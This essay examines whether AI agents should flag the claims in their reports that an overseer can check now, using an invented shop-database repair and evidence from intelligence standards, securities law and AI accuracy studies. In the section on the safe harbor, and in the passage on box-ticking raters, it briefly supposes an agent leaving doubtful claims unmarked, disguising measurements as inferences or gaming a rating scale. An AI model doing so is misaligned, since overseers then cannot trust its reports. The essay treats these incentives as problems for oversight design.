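# Should AI systems mark which of their claims an overseer can check now?

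## What it means for a claim to be checkable now

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing software, and then reports on what it did. Like an ordinary chatbot answer, the report usually mixes statements that a reader could confirm the same day with explanations, predictions and opinions, all in the same tone. One proposal for making AI output easier to supervise is to have the system mark the claims its overseer can check now. A claim here is a single statement that a person can assess on its own. The overseer is whoever has the job of judging the output, from an ordinary user to a professional auditor. A mark is a visible sign on a claim with a pointer to the check, such as a command to run or a file to open.

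Take an invented case. An online shop has a slow database, an agent repairs it in early December, and its report contains five claims:

- (A) All 312 tests pass.
- (B) The slowdown came from a missing index.
- (C) The repair changed no customer record.
- (D) Pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale.
- (E) The new design is easier to maintain.

The tests are small programs that each confirm one behaviour of the software. An index is a lookup table that lets a database find a row without reading all the others.

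Claim A is an observation, a claim about something seen, measured or recorded. In this case, the tests ran and each left a result. Claim B is an inference, because it goes beyond the record. The record may show that the agent added an index and that the shop's pages then loaded faster, but the agent may also have restarted the server that afternoon, and the restart could have caused the improvement. Claim D is a forecast, a claim about the future that a later event can settle. Claim E is a judgment, which depends on interpretation, degree or value. No fixed procedure settles it, and two competent engineers can read the same code and disagree about E without either having made a mistake.

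C is harder to classify because its wording doesn't show how the agent reached it. If the agent compared every customer row with a copy from before the repair, C reports a measurement and is an observation. If the agent only reasoned that its script contained no command that writes to the customer table, C is an inference. From here on, C counts as an observation, assuming the agent made the comparison.

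### Who is checking, when, and with what

A claim is checkable now if a given overseer can settle it with the evidence, skill and time available today. Whether the same claim is checkable can change with the overseer, the date, the access and the budget.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it | Engineer with server access, December | Shop's owner, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Observation | Running the tests again | Yes, in minutes | No |
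| B | Inference | Restoring the old database on a spare machine and adding only the index | Yes, given half a day | No |
| C | Observation | Comparing every customer row with a copy from before the repair | Yes, if she can get the copy | No |
| D | Forecast | Load times during the sale | No | No |
| E | Judgment | No fixed procedure | No | No |

Some of these entries are easy to change. In February the owner can settle D herself by looking at the load times, which takes no training. She could settle A in December if the test server published its results on a page that the agent cannot alter. If the engineer has half an hour rather than half a day, B drops off her list.

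Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, combine three of the four factors in one expression. They define the cost of verifying a task as the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to become apparent, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment takes years to become apparent. Experts can often tell sooner how something will turn out, but they also charge more, and if their wage rises faster than their speed, their check costs more. Catalini and colleagues call a task economically unverifiable when checking it costs more than anyone will pay. The expression has no term for access. If the hosting company deleted the only old copy of the customer table, C can't be checked at any price.

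Researchers who build fact-checking software often attach the label to the sentence instead. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) borrows a prompt that tells a model to judge verifiability "solely on the content of the claim itself" and counts any claim of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur" as verifiable. D would pass that test if the agent wrote "if the January sale doubles traffic, pages will still load in under 200 milliseconds", but the owner still couldn't settle it in December. Judging the sentence alone can also exclude claims that the overseer can check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) labels a statement "ambiguous" if it lacks context or a timeframe. A would plausibly get that label because it names neither the software nor the version, although the engineer who ordered the repair knows both.

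Whether a claim can be checked depends largely on the overseer's situation, so it is a separate question from what kind of claim it is. "The server ran out of memory at 3:10 on Tuesday morning" is a plain observation, but if the agent deleted the log while clearing disk space, nobody can check it. A mathematical claim may rest on reasoning that an expert would need months to follow. But if the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and the overseer only has to run the checker and make sure that the theorem it certifies is the one she cares about.

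In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer drew a related distinction between what people can verify in practice and what they can verify in principle. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what observations would settle the question. Spacecraft have since mapped the far side and its mountains. The claim became verifiable in practice without a change of wording, as D will in February.

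Ayer wanted the distinction for a theory of meaning, on which a sentence that nobody could verify even in principle has no factual content. That theory fared badly. A course handout, University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), sets out Alonzo Church's argument that Ayer's revised definition counts any sentence as verifiable. An overseer can use the distinction without accepting the theory. Ayer also held that experience can make a factual claim probable but never certain, so "settle" here should mean only to check a claim well enough to act on it. He noted that no finite series of observations proves a general law, because the law covers infinitely many cases. C is also general ("no customer record"), but the shop has a finite number of customers, so a computer can compare all the rows.

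### How much of what people ask about is checkable

*What do people want to fact-check?* (Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of how many claims can be checked. The researchers asked people recruited online to enter statements they were unsure about into an AI fact-checking tool, and kept 2,473 statements from the 457 people who passed an attention check. They found that 64.3% were directly verifiable, meaning that records, data or plain observation could settle them. Another 14.3% were indirectly verifiable, through expert interpretation or modelling, and 21.4% were not verifiable. Under the same labelling procedure, 95.5% of a sample from FEVER, a standard benchmark for fact-checking software, was directly verifiable, so developers who tune their systems on FEVER will seldom encounter unverifiable claims.

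The percentages are rough. One language model, GPT-OSS-20B, assigned every label, and no human did any of the labeling. The prompt gives the same two example sentences for "direct" and "indirect". It also includes an instruction to choose "unverifiable" in most cases of doubt between that label and "indirect", which probably inflates the "unverifiable" group. That group mixes different kinds of claims. The prompt's examples include a prediction that a politician will run for president in 2028, a moral claim about taxing the rich, and a claim that a named person is on a certain list. Time will settle the prediction, and access to the list would settle the third claim, but nothing will settle the moral claim in the same way. A fact-checking website may be able to treat all three alike, but an overseer would want to treat each differently.

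The cross-tabulations in Ghafouri and colleagues are relevant to the two axes. The model labelled 85% of statistical claims directly verifiable, 47% of causal claims indirectly verifiable, and 63% of normative claims (those about what is right or ought to happen) unverifiable. The kind of claim is therefore a useful clue to whether anyone can check it, but not reliable enough to replace asking whether each claim can be checked.

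### Truth, confidence, citations and importance

A mark on claim A means that the engineer can find out whether the tests pass, but they may fail. In the data of Ghafouri and colleagues, the directly verifiable statements had an average veracity score of only 0.61, on a scale from 0 for false or unsupported to 1 for well supported. This shows that a claim can be checkable without being true. It doesn't indicate how often an AI agent is right, because a language model produced those scores too and the participants had picked statements they doubted.

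Whether a claim is checkable is also separate from how confident the agent says it is. The agent might state 99% confidence in E, which no procedure settles, and 60% in C, which an overseer could settle in two minutes by comparing the rows. A reader who takes the mark as a sign of confidence will trust C too much and, quite possibly, E too little.

Citations are the most likely source of confusion, since a link suggests that the reader can check the claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems, now superseded, had cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% did not open, and 3 to 13% were missing from a large web archive and had probably never existed. This part of the problem is fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three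 models a tool for testing links, the share of broken ones fell below 1%.

A citation can have a working link and still not support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from AI agents working on open biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% failed to resolve. Of those that did resolve, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to an AI judge; a judge from another model family put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, an agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91%, which was roughly correct, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Claim A needs no citation, only the command that reruns the tests.

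Researchers study the importance of claims under the name "check-worthiness". *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) distinguishes factual claims important enough to check, factual claims that are not, and statements that make no factual claim. *WildClaims* (2025) likewise separates factual claims in real chatbot conversations from those worth checking. "The test run took 41 seconds" is checkable, but nobody needs to check it. Importance, like checkability, depends on the overseer. The prompt in *MultiCW* (2026) rules out any claim that lacks public significance, which suits a newspaper. Claim C, which is about one shop's customer records, would probably not be worth checking by that rule, but the owner would surely disagree.

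### What a check is worth

Whether to check a claim is a question about costs. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss if it is false, and c the cost of checking. The rule is to check when

p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that A is false, that a failing test would cost the shop $2,000, and that running the tests again costs $10 of the engineer's time. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, so the check gains $90 on average, assuming it always catches the fault and the repair is free. Under those assumptions, checking A is worthwhile as long as the chance that A is false is above $10 / $2,000, or 0.5%. If the check caught only half the faults, the expected saving at a 5% chance would be $50, still well above $10.

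Factories have used this rule for decades. W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control theorist, advised manufacturers to work out a break-even rate by dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the product later. If the share of defective parts was above that rate, they should inspect every incoming part, and otherwise none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his examples. A television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and fixing a bad one cost $30. The break-even rate was 1% but the actual defect rate was 0.015%, so testing every circuit wasted money. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction saved money.

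Somebody has to know p, the error rate, to apply Deming's rule. The rule holds only while the supplier's process is stable, so the buyer must keep inspecting enough parts to be sure that it is. The same goes for AI output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the standard result that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some threshold takes about 3 divided by the threshold in audits, all of them clean. For claim A, the engineer would have to check about 600 claims of the same sort, and find every one true, before it was safe to stop checking.

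In the formula, stated confidence bears on p, and importance bears on L. A mark bears on c, because the overseer learns from it that a check exists and where to start.

Lowering c may matter more than it seems. Lijo models a worker who looks for an error in an AI draft, where the chance of having found it rises with time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. A worker who knows the AI's error rate should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to a threshold. That threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time lost when an error is missed rather than caught and repaired. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a missed error takes up 600 minutes later and a caught one takes 10 minutes to repair, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%.

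A more accurate AI therefore does not reduce the errors that get through, as long as its error rate stays above the threshold, because the worker checks for less time. Easier checking does reduce them. If marks halved the time needed to find an error, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%, and the best checking time for an AI that errs in 5% of its drafts would also fall, from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. This prediction comes from a simple model, and Lijo tested two other predictions in an experiment with AI reviewers, but not this one.

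### Thirty minutes and forty claims

Overseers run out of time before they can check every claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du et al., 2026), 22 people used AI and charting tools to check claims in an article against the dataset behind it. They reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes a claim. At that pace, an engineer with thirty minutes could check seven of the forty claims in a report.

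The engineer has to choose which seven claims to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows, for checks on the majority votes of AI models, that when every check takes the same effort and the budget is fixed, the best policy is to check in descending order of expected gain. When some checks take longer than others, a sensible ranking goes by expected gain per minute. The engineer can make a fair guess at how much an error would lose, and perhaps at how likely one is. But she often cannot tell whether a claim can be settled today until she has spent her four minutes on it. In the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 15 of the 133 verdicts were that the claim was unverifiable.

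Suppose 25 of the forty claims cannot be settled that day and she cannot tell which. If she picked seven at random, she would settle between two and three on average. With accurate marks, she would settle all seven, and if the pointers cut each check to two minutes, she could check all fifteen checkable claims in her half hour.

These gains depend on the marks being right. If the model marks a claim she can't check, she wastes time finding that out, and if it fails to mark one she can, she may miss the chance to check it. How well models can tell the two sorts of claim apart is an empirical question. The lack of a mark also doesn't make a claim safe to ignore. More money may depend on D than on the other four claims together, and in December the owner may do best to run a trial with simulated traffic or hold back part of the fee until February.

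## Rules and proposals that ask for facts to be separated from forecasts

American intelligence agencies require their analysts to distinguish what they know from what they conclude, and American securities law gives companies a reason to label their forecasts. Neither rule depends on whether the reader can check a statement. But people have labeled their own claims under both for years, so there is some evidence about what goes wrong when they do.

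### Kent's airfield

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives an early account of the distinction between facts and forecasts. Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the CIA, describes an officer briefing his superiors on photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer first says that a foreign country has built an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is about as close to plain fact as possible. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is an estimate of something already true or false, and his evidence is circumstantial because it rests on the only aircraft there being military. Finally, he says that the country will possibly, or probably, lengthen the runway. Perhaps nobody knows whether that is true, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

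In the online shop's report, A (all 312 tests pass) is like the statement about the runway's length. B (the slowdown came from a missing index) is like the statement that the airfield is military, because the slowdown had a definite cause but the agent has only indirect evidence of it. D (about load times through the January sale) is like the statement about lengthening the runway.

Kent's distinction is only partly like such a mark, because he sorts statements by how much the speaker can know, whereas a mark depends on what the overseer can find out. A policymaker who is told the length of a runway can't send up his own aircraft to measure it, so he can't check the statement even though it is a fact. The engineer can settle B in half a day, although it was an estimate for the agent.

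Kent also observed that the most important passages in intelligence writing contain far more estimates than facts, because governments guard the information other governments most want. AI reports may have the same pattern for a different reason. An owner wants to know whether the shop will survive the sale, but most of the claims that can be checked are about what the agent did last week.

Much of the essay is about a failure of wording. In March 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he learned that the State Department's planners had read the phrase as much lower odds, he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Even their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, though this is only one phrase in one document.

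Kent's remedy was a table that tied a few words to numbers, with "probable" at about 75%. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted it as bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The phrase "checkable now" could also lack an agreed meaning if used alone, since one reader might take it to mean five minutes' work and another a week with a consultant. Adding a pointer to the check, such as the command that reruns the tests, removes most of that ambiguity because every reader gets the same command.

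### The directive and its raters

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, is a binding directive for American intelligence analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees their agencies, first issued it in 2007, after a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes had led Congress to demand standards for analysis. One of its nine "tradecraft" standards requires analysts to "clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information" from assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. That definition of judgment is broad enough to include B, D and E (the new design is easier to maintain).

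Under the same standard, an analyst should also state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst should name indicators that would change the judgment. For D, the agent might write that it assumes traffic will be no higher than last January's, and that slow load times on the first morning of the sale would be an early sign of trouble.

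Another of the nine standards is that analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A scheme that rewards checkable claims probably needs a similar rule, because otherwise an agent could leave out D and E and report only that the tests pass.

ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports, according to *Objectivity*, an archived page from its website. The rating guide does not appear to be public, but Van Gelder, whose research group studied the rating method, describes how it works. Two raters discuss a report and agree on a grade for each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), with written comments, and a third rater checks their work. The standard on accurate judgments has its own scale, from "unclear" to "unconditioned".

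Individual raters do not agree well with one another. Van Gelder's group gave two hours of training to 15 people who had experience marking essays, then had them grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured reliability, or how well the raters agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a value below 0.40 is poor. For the total score, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, which counts as good, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. On the individual standards, the reliability of single raters ranged from poor to fair. ODNI's own staff may agree more or less than these raters did, because these raters were new to the directive but real intelligence reports are harder to grade.

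Raters could agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Van Gelder warns of "box-ticking", in which a tired rater gives credit for visible signs that a report separates information from judgment, without checking whether it does so correctly. One participant complained that the scale rewarded authors just for putting information under separate headings, even when they did it badly. An AI trained against such a scale could learn to supply the headings. Marks have an advantage here because the engineer only has to follow the pointer and try to settle the claim, rather than grade how well an agent "distinguished" anything.

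Intelligence agencies have had even more trouble with confidence levels, which analysts use to label their judgments "high", "moderate" or "low". The 2007 directive required analysts to state a level but did not define the levels. According to a 2019 research paper that ODNI released in 2024, agencies mostly agreed on the three names but not on the criteria. Some considered only source quality, while others also weighed the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Repeated guidance did not end the confusion, and analysts appeared to default to "moderate". This is a reason to be wary of a middle setting such as "partly checkable", which an agent could attach to almost any claim.

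### What an AI tool would have to do

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, applies the analysts' standard to AI. McMahon, an intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose the standard on separating information from judgment and the one on alternative explanations, partly because a simple AI tool with a sample data set could be tested on them. The paper refers to a recommended experiment but reports no results, so its conclusion that AI tools "may well" be able to meet the two standards was a guess in 2024.

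Under the listed requirements, the tool must cite documents that the analyst can open and show which words come directly from them. It must also be able to report facts without characterising them. McMahon's example is a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" replaces an observation with an inference, and a reader who sees only the summary can't recover what the team saw. The tool may add that such driving can indicate counter-surveillance, but it should say so separately and cite a source for the connection. If a later report reveals that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise the inference and leave the record of the driving unchanged.

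Agents that repair software can make the same mistake. "The repair fixed the slowdown" combines two facts from the logs (the new index and the faster pages) with the causal claim in B, but it sounds like a report of something the agent saw. The agent has to separate these claims before it can sensibly mark which ones an overseer can check now.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

Companies in the United States also face the problem of sentences that mix facts with forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" that protects many forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, from lawsuits by investors. It does not cover statements made in financial statements or initial public offerings, among other exclusions.

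A company can qualify in two main ways. It can identify the statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings about what might make the forecast wrong, or it can win because investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The label "forward-looking" helps a company considerably if it is later sued, because for a statement of present fact, courts generally let investors win by proving recklessness, which is easier. Several federal appeals courts also read the two routes as independent, so a forecast with good enough warnings is protected even if the speaker knew it was false.

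Many sentences contain both a fact and a forecast. Tellabs, a maker of telecommunications equipment, told investors that sales of its main product were "still going strong". In 2008 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that this described both current and future sales, and that the safe harbor did not protect the claim about current sales. In a 2017 case against Quality Systems, a medical software company, the federal appeals court for the western states took the same approach to statements about the company's current sales prospects. It added that if a forecast rests on a false statement of present fact, warnings attached to the forecast are unlikely to be adequate unless the company admits the statement is false.

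Courts have differed on this. In a 1999 case against the drug maker Ivax, investors complained that the company had left a factor out of its list of factors behind a forecast. Some of the listed factors were known facts, but the appeals court in Atlanta treated the whole list as forward-looking. Under that approach, a known fact can gain the protection given to forecasts when it is listed alongside forward-looking statements.

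The approach in Tellabs seems the better model for an AI's report. Suppose the agent writes, "The new index is working well and will keep pages fast through the sale." The first half describes December, and the second half is a forecast about January. If the agent marks the whole sentence as checkable now, the mark wrongly covers the forecast. If it leaves the sentence unmarked, the overseer isn't told that the first half can be checked. The agent therefore has to divide the sentence before marking it.

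The Supreme Court addressed statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors sued over the statement. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, a reasonable investor will expect it to have looked into the question, and may be misled if it never consulted a lawyer. The company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, and investors who sue must identify particular facts it omitted.

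*Omnicare* suggests a way to handle E. A reader will assume that the agent compared the new design with the old one, and the record shows whether the agent opened the old code. The agent could leave E unmarked and add a marked claim underneath: "I read both versions, and the new one has 1,400 fewer lines." If the agent never read the old version, E would be misleading even if most engineers agreed with it.

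The safe harbor also gives companies a reason to mislabel facts as forecasts. In both the Tellabs and Quality Systems cases, the company argued that statements about the present deserved the protection Congress gave to forecasts. Marking checkable claims would create a similar incentive, because unmarked claims would be treated more leniently. If an overseer checks marked claims and punishes the false ones, an agent that doubts C (the repair changed no customer record) gains by leaving it unmarked. The agent could also write "the repair should not have affected customer records", which presents a measurement as an inference. The overseer therefore has to check unmarked claims too, and how to sample them and set penalties are questions for auditing.

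### What developers ask of their models

AI developers' published rules for their models' behaviour already cover honesty and uncertainty. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the 2025 editions, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to be open about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

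That ranking deals with the incentive problem better than the safe harbor, under which a company loses almost nothing by calling a statement forward-looking. Under the ranking, hedging reduces the penalty for a wrong answer but also the reward for a right one, so a model that hedged everything would do badly.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. The listed changes do not include a requirement to mark which claims an overseer can check now.

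Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in its current form in January 2026, asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs and to convey them with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its standards for professional work include honesty about what Claude did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. The constitution also notes that because Claude works so fast, it may need to take active steps to let humans oversee its work. Marking the claims an overseer can check now would be one such step, but the constitution doesn't ask for it.

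An agent could follow all of these rules and still not tell its overseers how to check a claim, or whether they can. Suppose it runs the tests, they pass, and it confidently reports "All 312 tests pass." That report is honest and well calibrated, but the engineer still has to find out which command to run and on which version of the software, and the owner never learns that she has no way to check.

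### Quotes, tags and types of answer

Three proposals from outside the AI companies come closer. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI should answer a factual question by quoting a passage or data table exactly from a primary source and naming the human who wrote it. The reader could expand the quotation into the full document with one click. A cheap second model would confirm that the main model had copied the source correctly, and any inference would carry a separate label. The post includes instructions that make a current chatbot do roughly this, giving a one-line summary, the quoted passage, then the date and a link.

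For claim A, the equivalent would be the last lines of the test output, copied exactly, with a link to the full log. The main advantage is that the reader wouldn't have to look for the evidence. The post's author complains that people rarely open ordinary citation links because doing so is a nuisance.

A commenter objected that the method works only when somebody has already stated the fact explicitly and at the right level, and that it has no equivalent for explanation, synthesis or original reasoning. The author conceded that these are most of what people want from language models, but replied that the model should retrieve sources, write its synthesis, check the result against the sources, and show them beside the text. This helps with the facts that go into a synthesis, but it helps less with the step from those facts to the conclusion, which is what the engineer doubts in B. Another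 commenter argued that only outside developers could offer the feature, because AI companies restrict long quotations to avoid copyright suits. Copyright is an obstacle to quoting news articles and books, but not to quoting a company's own test logs.

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious set of five tools to help people work out what to trust. One of them, "provenance tracing", would break documents into single claims, tag each as a clear factual question or a personal opinion, and trace it back through its citations to the original data. Another would track the reliability of public figures by sorting their past statements into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the factual claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened later. In a "pedantic mode", an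 AI would avoid any statement that a careful reader could interpret in a way that makes it false.

The reliability tracker raises the question of whether D is a prediction or a promise. The January load times will show whether D comes true in either case, but the owner has a stronger argument for holding back part of the fee if D is a promise.

Forethought lists several difficulties with its proposal. The tracing tool would apply language models to one another's output, so errors could build up along the chain. Judging a source's credibility is partly subjective. The complete system would also be hard to start because it is complex and most useful at large scale. Forethought suggests that builders could begin with parts that are useful alone, such as a tool that splits and tags claims. It also expects that if readers put little trust in AI outputs without sources, developers would have a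 reason to supply them. That depends on readers noticing when sources are missing and caring about it, and Forethought doubts that most people would seek such tools out.

Cost is unlikely to stop the simpler parts. For a related tool that flags misleading rhetoric, Forethought assumes five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) per call. An hour's reading would take 3 million tokens and cost at least $1 at 2025 prices, perhaps far more with a better model. At the same rates, tagging a report with forty one-sentence claims would take 200,000 tokens and cost about seven cents at the low end. Even at a hundred times that price, it would cost less than the $10 of engineer's time needed to rerun the shop's tests.

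Under the third proposal, readers sort AI answers themselves. Lo (2026), in *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer*, divides the answers into four types. Factual answers can in principle be checked against evidence. Interpretive answers depend on which evidence the system selected. Constructive answers, such as a draft eulogy, are made rather than discovered, and strategic answers advise on what to do. Lo, the university librarian at the University of Virginia, notes that AI systems deliver all four in much the same fluent tone. When he asked Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers, the AI answer began with a number, followed by an explanation that quality and context could matter more than hours. For an interpretive answer like that one, he suggests asking for the strongest evidence for a different conclusion.

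Real answers mix the types, and Lo grants that they are "not airtight boxes". *The CARE approach for academic librarians* (2026), the journal article where he first proposed them, offers the types as a way of noticing what sort of work an answer is doing, not as a strict taxonomy. That is a fair defence of a reading habit, but it wouldn't work for a mark, which an agent has to either place or leave off. Marking single claims instead of whole answers removes some of the mixing, though sentences like the one about Tellabs's sales would still mix types.

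The four schemes that sort statements would divide the shop's five claims roughly as follows.

| Claim | Kent | ODNI | Forethought (provenance tag) | Lo | Can the engineer settle it in half a day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests pass | Fact | Information | Factual question | Factual | Yes |
| B: missing index | Estimate | Judgment | Factual question | Interpretive | Yes |
| C: no record changed | Fact | Information | Factual question | Factual | Yes, with the old copy |
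| D: fast through the sale | Estimate | Judgment | Factual question | No clear type | No |
| E: easier to maintain | No clear place | Judgment | Opinion | Interpretive | No |

B and D cause the mismatches. Kent, ODNI and Lo would separate B from the plain facts, even though the engineer can settle it by late afternoon. Nobody can settle D before the sale, but Forethought's tag would group it with the plain facts.

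## How reliable different kinds of AI claim are, and how far people trust them

Intelligence directives and securities law both treat forecasts and conclusions as less secure than facts. Whether the same is true of an AI system's claims is an empirical question. An overseer's trust in a kind of claim is calibrated if it matches how often claims of that kind are right. To test calibration, a researcher has to measure both how often each kind of claim is right and how far people rely on it. Researchers have measured both, but rarely in the same study, so any comparison between them is rough.

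### How often each kind is right

The most direct evidence on observations and inferences comes from Kosmos, an AI system that Edison Scientific built to do research. A scientist supplies a dataset and a question, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers before it writes its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to label each of 102 statements from three of these reports "supported" or "refuted". The scientists could not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, and how they judged a statement depended on where it came from.

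| Source of the statement | What the scientist did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Published literature | Searched for papers that supported it | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis of the two | Judged whether it followed from a summary of the context | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives the percentages and the total, and these imply the counts.

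In the shop's report, A (all 312 tests pass) and C (the repair changed no customer record) resemble the data-analysis statements, while B (the slowdown came from a missing index) resembles the synthesis statements. Much like B, one refuted synthesis statement went from a finding to an explanation. Kosmos had found that a certain group of fats made up 31.0% of a larger class in the brains of cooled mice, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. It concluded that the brain was remodelling its fats to adapt to cold. The scientist took the figures as given but rejected the conclusion, partly because untreated mice fell between the two groups and partly because such a small shift might have no effect.

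Even among observations, about one data-analysis statement in seven failed. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances, but the scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak one. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. An engineer who skips C because it is "just a measurement" takes the same kind of risk.

The synthesis figure needs more caution than the other two. It comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The scientists also had instructions to assume that the context was correct and to judge only whether the conclusion was reasonable, so a statement could pass even if an analysis it relied on was wrong. If a conclusion depends on two analyses, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, both will be right 73% of the time. If the step from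 them to the conclusion is reasonable 57.9% of the time, both analyses will be right and the step reasonable in only 42% of cases.

Edison Scientific also ran this test on its own product in 2025, and newer systems may well do better. The ranking will probably hold longer than the rates. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak synthesis score to the system's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The outside scientists also noticed that it tended to overstate its claims.

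### Forecasts can be strong claims

Evidence from forecasting contests suggests that forecasts should not rank below inferences in reliability, even though nobody can check them yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 events, and the professionals forecast 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

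Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. They still have some advantage as individuals, and took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. The result also depends heavily on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

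Another comparison points the same way, though its result is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which a team of professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season.

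These scores measure how good a forecaster is relative to others, not what percentage of its claims are right. That percentage is often the wrong measure for forecasts, because a bot that gives an event a 70% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the event doesn't happen. The better test is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Human crowds can pass this test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, in which the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

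So a claim that can't be checked today can still deserve a good deal of trust. Claim D forecasts that pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale. If the owner treated its missing mark as a warning, she might trust a sound forecast too little.

D differs from the contest questions in ways that should make the owner cautious. The contest bots were built to forecast and give probabilities, while the shop's agent was built to repair software, gives no probability, and is predicting the success of its own work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, is still an open problem. D is probably a conditional forecast, since it depends on January's traffic. The owner could ask the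 agent for a probability and have a separate forecasting system answer the same question.

Claim E (the new design is easier to maintain) has no accuracy rate, because no fixed procedure settles whether it is true. Researchers can measure how often competent engineers agree with the agent's judgments, but high agreement could mean only that the agent shares the engineers' tastes.

### How far people rely on each kind

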